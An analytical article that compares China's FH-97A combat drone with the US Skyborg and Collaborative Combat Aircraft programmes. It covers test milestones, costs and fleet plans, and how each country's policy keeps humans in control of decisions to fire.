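CETC, a state-owned electronics group that works on swarms, warned in September 2026 that "hundreds of drones flying together" can look impressive without being effective in combat. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises CETC's article, in which the group judges Chinese swarms on five abilities.

| Ability | What CETC considers achieved | What CETC considers unfinished |
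|---|---|---|
| Survival | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms that hold up where the enemy denies them signals |
| Awareness | Drones pool their sensors to find and locate camouflaged targets | Spotting small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
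| Execution | A full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordinating air, ground and sea drones across military services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through practice against opponents | Learning unaided during an operation |

CETC has a reason to flatter its industry, so its admissions of shortcomings are more credible than its claims of success. The admissions also cover much of what Feihong advertises, because Hongshan's main selling point is coordinating different kinds of machines in the air, on land and at sea. The 2024 swarm flights are not evidence that Feihong is ahead of the rest of the industry, though it may be.

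Chinese swarms have already worked outside displays. In July 2026, Chinese meteorologists used one to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall, according to CCTV. A typhoon is a hard test of flying and radio links, but an enemy would also find and jam the frequency a swarm is using and shoot down the drone that relays messages between the others.

The Inner Mongolia demonstration will be easier if Feihong chooses the targets, route and radio frequencies in advance. A command that arrives on time shows only that the link works without interference. To show more, Feihong would have to let an independent opponent jam the link without warning, remove some drones partway through and move the targets after the software had made its plan. It would then have to publish how many tasks the remaining drones completed and how often a person intervened. No such figures are public for Hongshan or for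 any group of FH-97As.

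## How does the FH-97A compare with the US Skyborg and CCA programmes?

The US programmes have publicly demonstrated far more than Feihong has, since the best public evidence for the FH-97A is a photograph of a take-off. A fighter pilot has directed one of the new American drones in flight, both competing models have fired an air-to-air missile, and the US Air Force has ordered both into production.

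The three also differ in kind. Skyborg was a research programme that developed autonomy software and tested it on existing drones. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a US Air Force programme for buying drones and, separately, the software that runs them. The FH-97A is one company's aircraft, with no published order.

### Skyborg's software core

Under Skyborg, the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored one Autonomy Core System for many airframes so that it would not have to develop new software for every new drone. The American contractor Leidos led the work. The core determined where an aircraft flew and how it manoeuvred, while the lower-level flight controls kept it stable.

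The core first flew on 29 April 2021 at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, aboard a Kratos UTAP-22 Mako, a small jet drone derived from an aerial target. The Air Force said that during the flight of two hours and ten minutes, the software followed navigation commands and kept the aircraft inside digital boundaries and within its safe limits. On 24 June it flew a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet drone, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. This was the more important result, because Skyborg's purpose was to move the same software between different manufacturers' aircraft. On 26 October two MQ-20s flew together and exchanged data to coordinate their movements.

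These were basic flying tests, with no enemy to react to. Even so, Feihong has not publicly shown two FH-97As doing what the two MQ-20s did in 2021.

The Air Force carried Skyborg's work over into CCA, most clearly the separation of software from aircraft. Skyborg had one software core for every airframe, whereas CCA has competing companies write software to a common standard. The MQ-20 also stayed in use as a stand-in while the new aircraft were in development. How much of Skyborg's code survives in CCA is not public.

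### CCA in late 2026

General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance first flew on 27 August 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First CCA Takes Flight*). Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury followed on 31 October. Anduril says the aircraft flew semi-autonomously instead of under remote control (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026). The Y marks a prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44, though press reports use both forms.

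The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. A YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after take-off during testing in April, and General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks until it had a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line by the end of July.

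The US Air Force buys the mission autonomy, the software that decides how to carry out a task, under separate contracts. In the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, officials call this "software sold separately". Six companies can compete for the work, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding for a first six-month round. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews a combat capability they need.

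All six have to follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned standard that separates the software from the aircraft. If it works as intended, the Air Force can replace a disappointing supplier without replacing the drones, and can use an improvement written for one type of drone on the other. Edwards Air Force Base lists a February 2026 announcement that the CCA programme had validated this approach. Feihong instead advertises flexibility in what the FH-97A carries. Newdick reports that its interchangeable payloads include radar, cameras and electronic surveillance equipment, but Feihong has not said whether another company's software could fly the drone.

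The US tested control of drones from a fighter in stages. Breaking Defense (2025) described a test in which the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, controlled an MQ-20 drone with a tablet. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a more demanding flight, in which the F-22 pilot changed the drone's route, sent it on patrol and gave it simulated threats to engage. In September 2026, General Atomics released a photograph of one of its CCAs in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E. In *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II*, D'Urso (2026) described the flight as preparation for joint operations.

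A month later, an F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA, Anduril's FQ-44. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, calls this a first and says that F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct CCAs in service. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot gave "high-level directives", so he or she did not steer the drone by hand. The test is relevant to the Chinese argument for two-seat fighters because it shows that one person can fly a fighter and give a drone orders. It does not show that one pilot could manage several drones while under attack.

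The Air Force announced in July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-42A fired one in November from its internal bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) explains that carrying missiles internally makes a drone harder for radar to detect. Both aircraft fired at digital targets, which exist only as data. The tests are impressive, but they show only that the aircraft can launch a missile safely and pass it the right information, not that they can shoot down an opponent who is manoeuvring and jamming.

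### Numbers and cost

Older figures for the size of the CCA fleet are now misleading. The Air Force first envisaged 100 CCAs by 2029. In June 2026 it planned more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the plan was for at least 500 by 2032. Congress has to fund these plans. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* puts CCA funding at $891 million for fiscal 2026 and the request for 2027 at $1.431 billion.

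The exact price of the CCA is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase, told reporters that the aircraft meet or beat a target of roughly $30 million, one third of the price of an F-35. At $30 million each, 500 would cost $15 billion. Asia Times cites two critics, Allen and Goldston, who say the target was once $3 million and has risen to between $25 million and $30 million. They worry that expensive extras are defeating the purpose of a cheap aircraft available in large numbers, and they expect no meaningful fleet before September 2029.

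Their criticism has some merit, because a commander will be more reluctant to risk a $30 million drone than a $3 million one. Feihong could have an advantage on price, but it has not published one, and a stealthy drone with two engines is unlikely to be very cheap. FlightGlobal argued in 2022 that Chinese drones would not need advanced AI to be useful, since large numbers of low-cost aircraft could saturate air defences and reveal where those defences are. That would require mass production, and there is no public evidence that the FH-97A is being mass-produced.

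Aita thought in September 2025 that China might deploy such drones before the United States. He noted that the YFQ-42A had first flown only days earlier, and contrasted American caution about quality with China's preference for increasing numbers quickly. His timing now looks doubtful, because he relied on a parade drone that was probably the GJ-12, and because the United States has since gone from a first flight to production contracts in ten months.

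### The two side by side

In the table, "demonstrated" means a test, photograph or contract is public, and "claimed" means the evidence is mainly a statement or animation from the maker or the air force. Skyborg has no column because it was not buying aircraft for service.

| | FH-97A | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | **Demonstrated:** full-size aircraft, photographed taking off | **Demonstrated:** two types flying since 2025, now in production |
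| Autonomy supplier | **Unknown:** presumably Feihong | **Demonstrated:** three companies funded, with a main supplier due in 2027 |
| Teaming with a crewed fighter | **Claimed:** shown only in animation | **Demonstrated:** F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 |
| Air-to-air missiles | **Claimed:** bay takes missiles, no known launch | **Demonstrated:** both types fired an AIM-120 at a digital target |
| Small drones released in flight | **Claimed:** animation of the 2021 design | **Unknown:** no known release from either type |
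| Price | **Unknown** | **Claimed:** no more than about $30 million each |
| Orders | **Unknown:** none published | **Demonstrated:** production contracts for both types |

The American precedent for releasing small drones comes from outside the CCA programme. On 26 March 2021, an XQ-58A Valkyrie, the Kratos drone that the first FH-97 closely resembled, released an ALTIUS-600 from its internal bay over the Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The ALTIUS-600 is a tube-launched drone in roughly the same weight class as the FH-901. The test showed that such an aircraft can safely release a small drone from its bay, but it involved only one, so it is not evidence of an American swarm either.

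The evidence that the FH-97A can work with a J-20 is much weaker. The only known depiction is a computer-generated video from 2022, described by FlightGlobal, in which four FH-97As take off from a runway to accompany one J-20. One of them dodges a missile and shoots down an aircraft chasing the fighter. An animator can produce this without any working software, so the video shows only what Feihong wanted customers to imagine.

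### What missing evidence is worth

The US Air Force tells the public far more than China's does. It has to ask Congress for money every year, its contractors compete partly through press releases, and a specialist press follows the tests. American statements aren't neutral, but a successful American missile shot is likely to become public within weeks, while a Chinese one could stay secret for years. The GJ-11 first flew in 2013, and China did not show it flying with crewed fighters until 2025. The lack of footage in 2020 was therefore very weak evidence that the GJ-11 could do nothing useful.

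The lack of film showing the FH-97A launching a missile or flying with a J-20 is some evidence that it has done neither, because Feihong is advertising the drone at an arms show and such film would help sell it. However, the company may lack permission to publish it. The FH-97A was also still a model in 2024, so it has had little time for advanced tests. The Fury's first announced missile shot came about eight months after its first flight, and it took almost a year for an F-22 pilot to direct it. The FH-97A could be at an early stage of similar testing, but nobody has published the date of its first flight.

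### Who decides to fire

The two governments describe human control in similar words, and both leave room for considerable autonomy. American policy rests on Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. It does require senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

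Feihong says the FH-97A can complete an attack after human authorisation, which could describe either an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The FH-97A would be semi-autonomous if an operator had picked out the aircraft it attacked, and autonomous if it had been authorised to attack before it found a target.

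The Air Force has promised more human control over CCAs than the directive requires. The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. Yet in the same announcement General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the tests show that CCAs can carry out "the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot decides to fire and the software then handles the launch steps, but they conflict if "parameters" can mean an area or a type of target within which the drone makes its own choice.

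White's phrase is close to Feihong's. The main difference is that the Air Force also says a person keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", whereas Feihong does not say whether anyone can call off an attack. The American promise is hard to keep when an enemy jams the link. A CCA that has lost contact would have to hold its fire, and in a war with China there would be strong pressure to relax that rule.

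China has set out its position mainly in papers for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A 2022 working paper divided these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, act without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what humans expect of them. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the category covers almost nothing a military would want to buy. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control and a person must be able to suspend them at any time. An FH-97A that continued an attack after losing its link would not be acceptable by this definition, though it might not meet the definition of unacceptable either. These papers are negotiating positions, and China is not known to have published a domestic rule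 as detailed as the American directive.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Even if both sides keep to it, a person would count as "involved" just by authorising an attack on whatever a drone may later find.

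### Will Chinese officers be allowed to decide?

A drone that needs human authorisation cannot act until someone gives it. Since 30 July 2026 the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has published at least four articles in favour of giving front-line commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL. The July article recommended mission command, the Western practice of giving subordinates an objective and letting them choose the method. In October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to ask for approval "level by level". They proposed automatically widening a unit's authority under sudden threat and narrowing it again afterwards.

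In November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute made the case most relevant to drones. They described Delta, the Ukrainian software that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. Troops using it can strike without asking for further permission if the target is inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. Authorisation for the FH-97A could work in much the same way. But Xu and Feng were writing about a foreign army, and soldiers can judge a doubtful target in a way that software may not be able to.

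American analysts doubt that the party will allow this, and they have some reason to, given how Chinese units are run. According to DroneXL, each unit has a Communist Party committee that supervises its important decisions, and a political commissar shares responsibility with the commander. Shi and Zhao want strategic and campaign-level operations to stay under central command, but their proposal could still cover a decision as small as a single drone attack. The articles and the doubts are therefore partly about different levels of decision.

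Officers and military researchers have argued for delegation in an official newspaper, which suggests that the leadership at least tolerates the idea. The articles do not show that any unit has received the authority. The party's distrust of junior officers could also be a reason to use autonomous drones. Senior commanders could set the area, target types and time limit in advance, and the software would apply those limits without a lieutenant's discretion. The commanders would formally keep control, but they would have to trust the software to recognise a target they had never seen.
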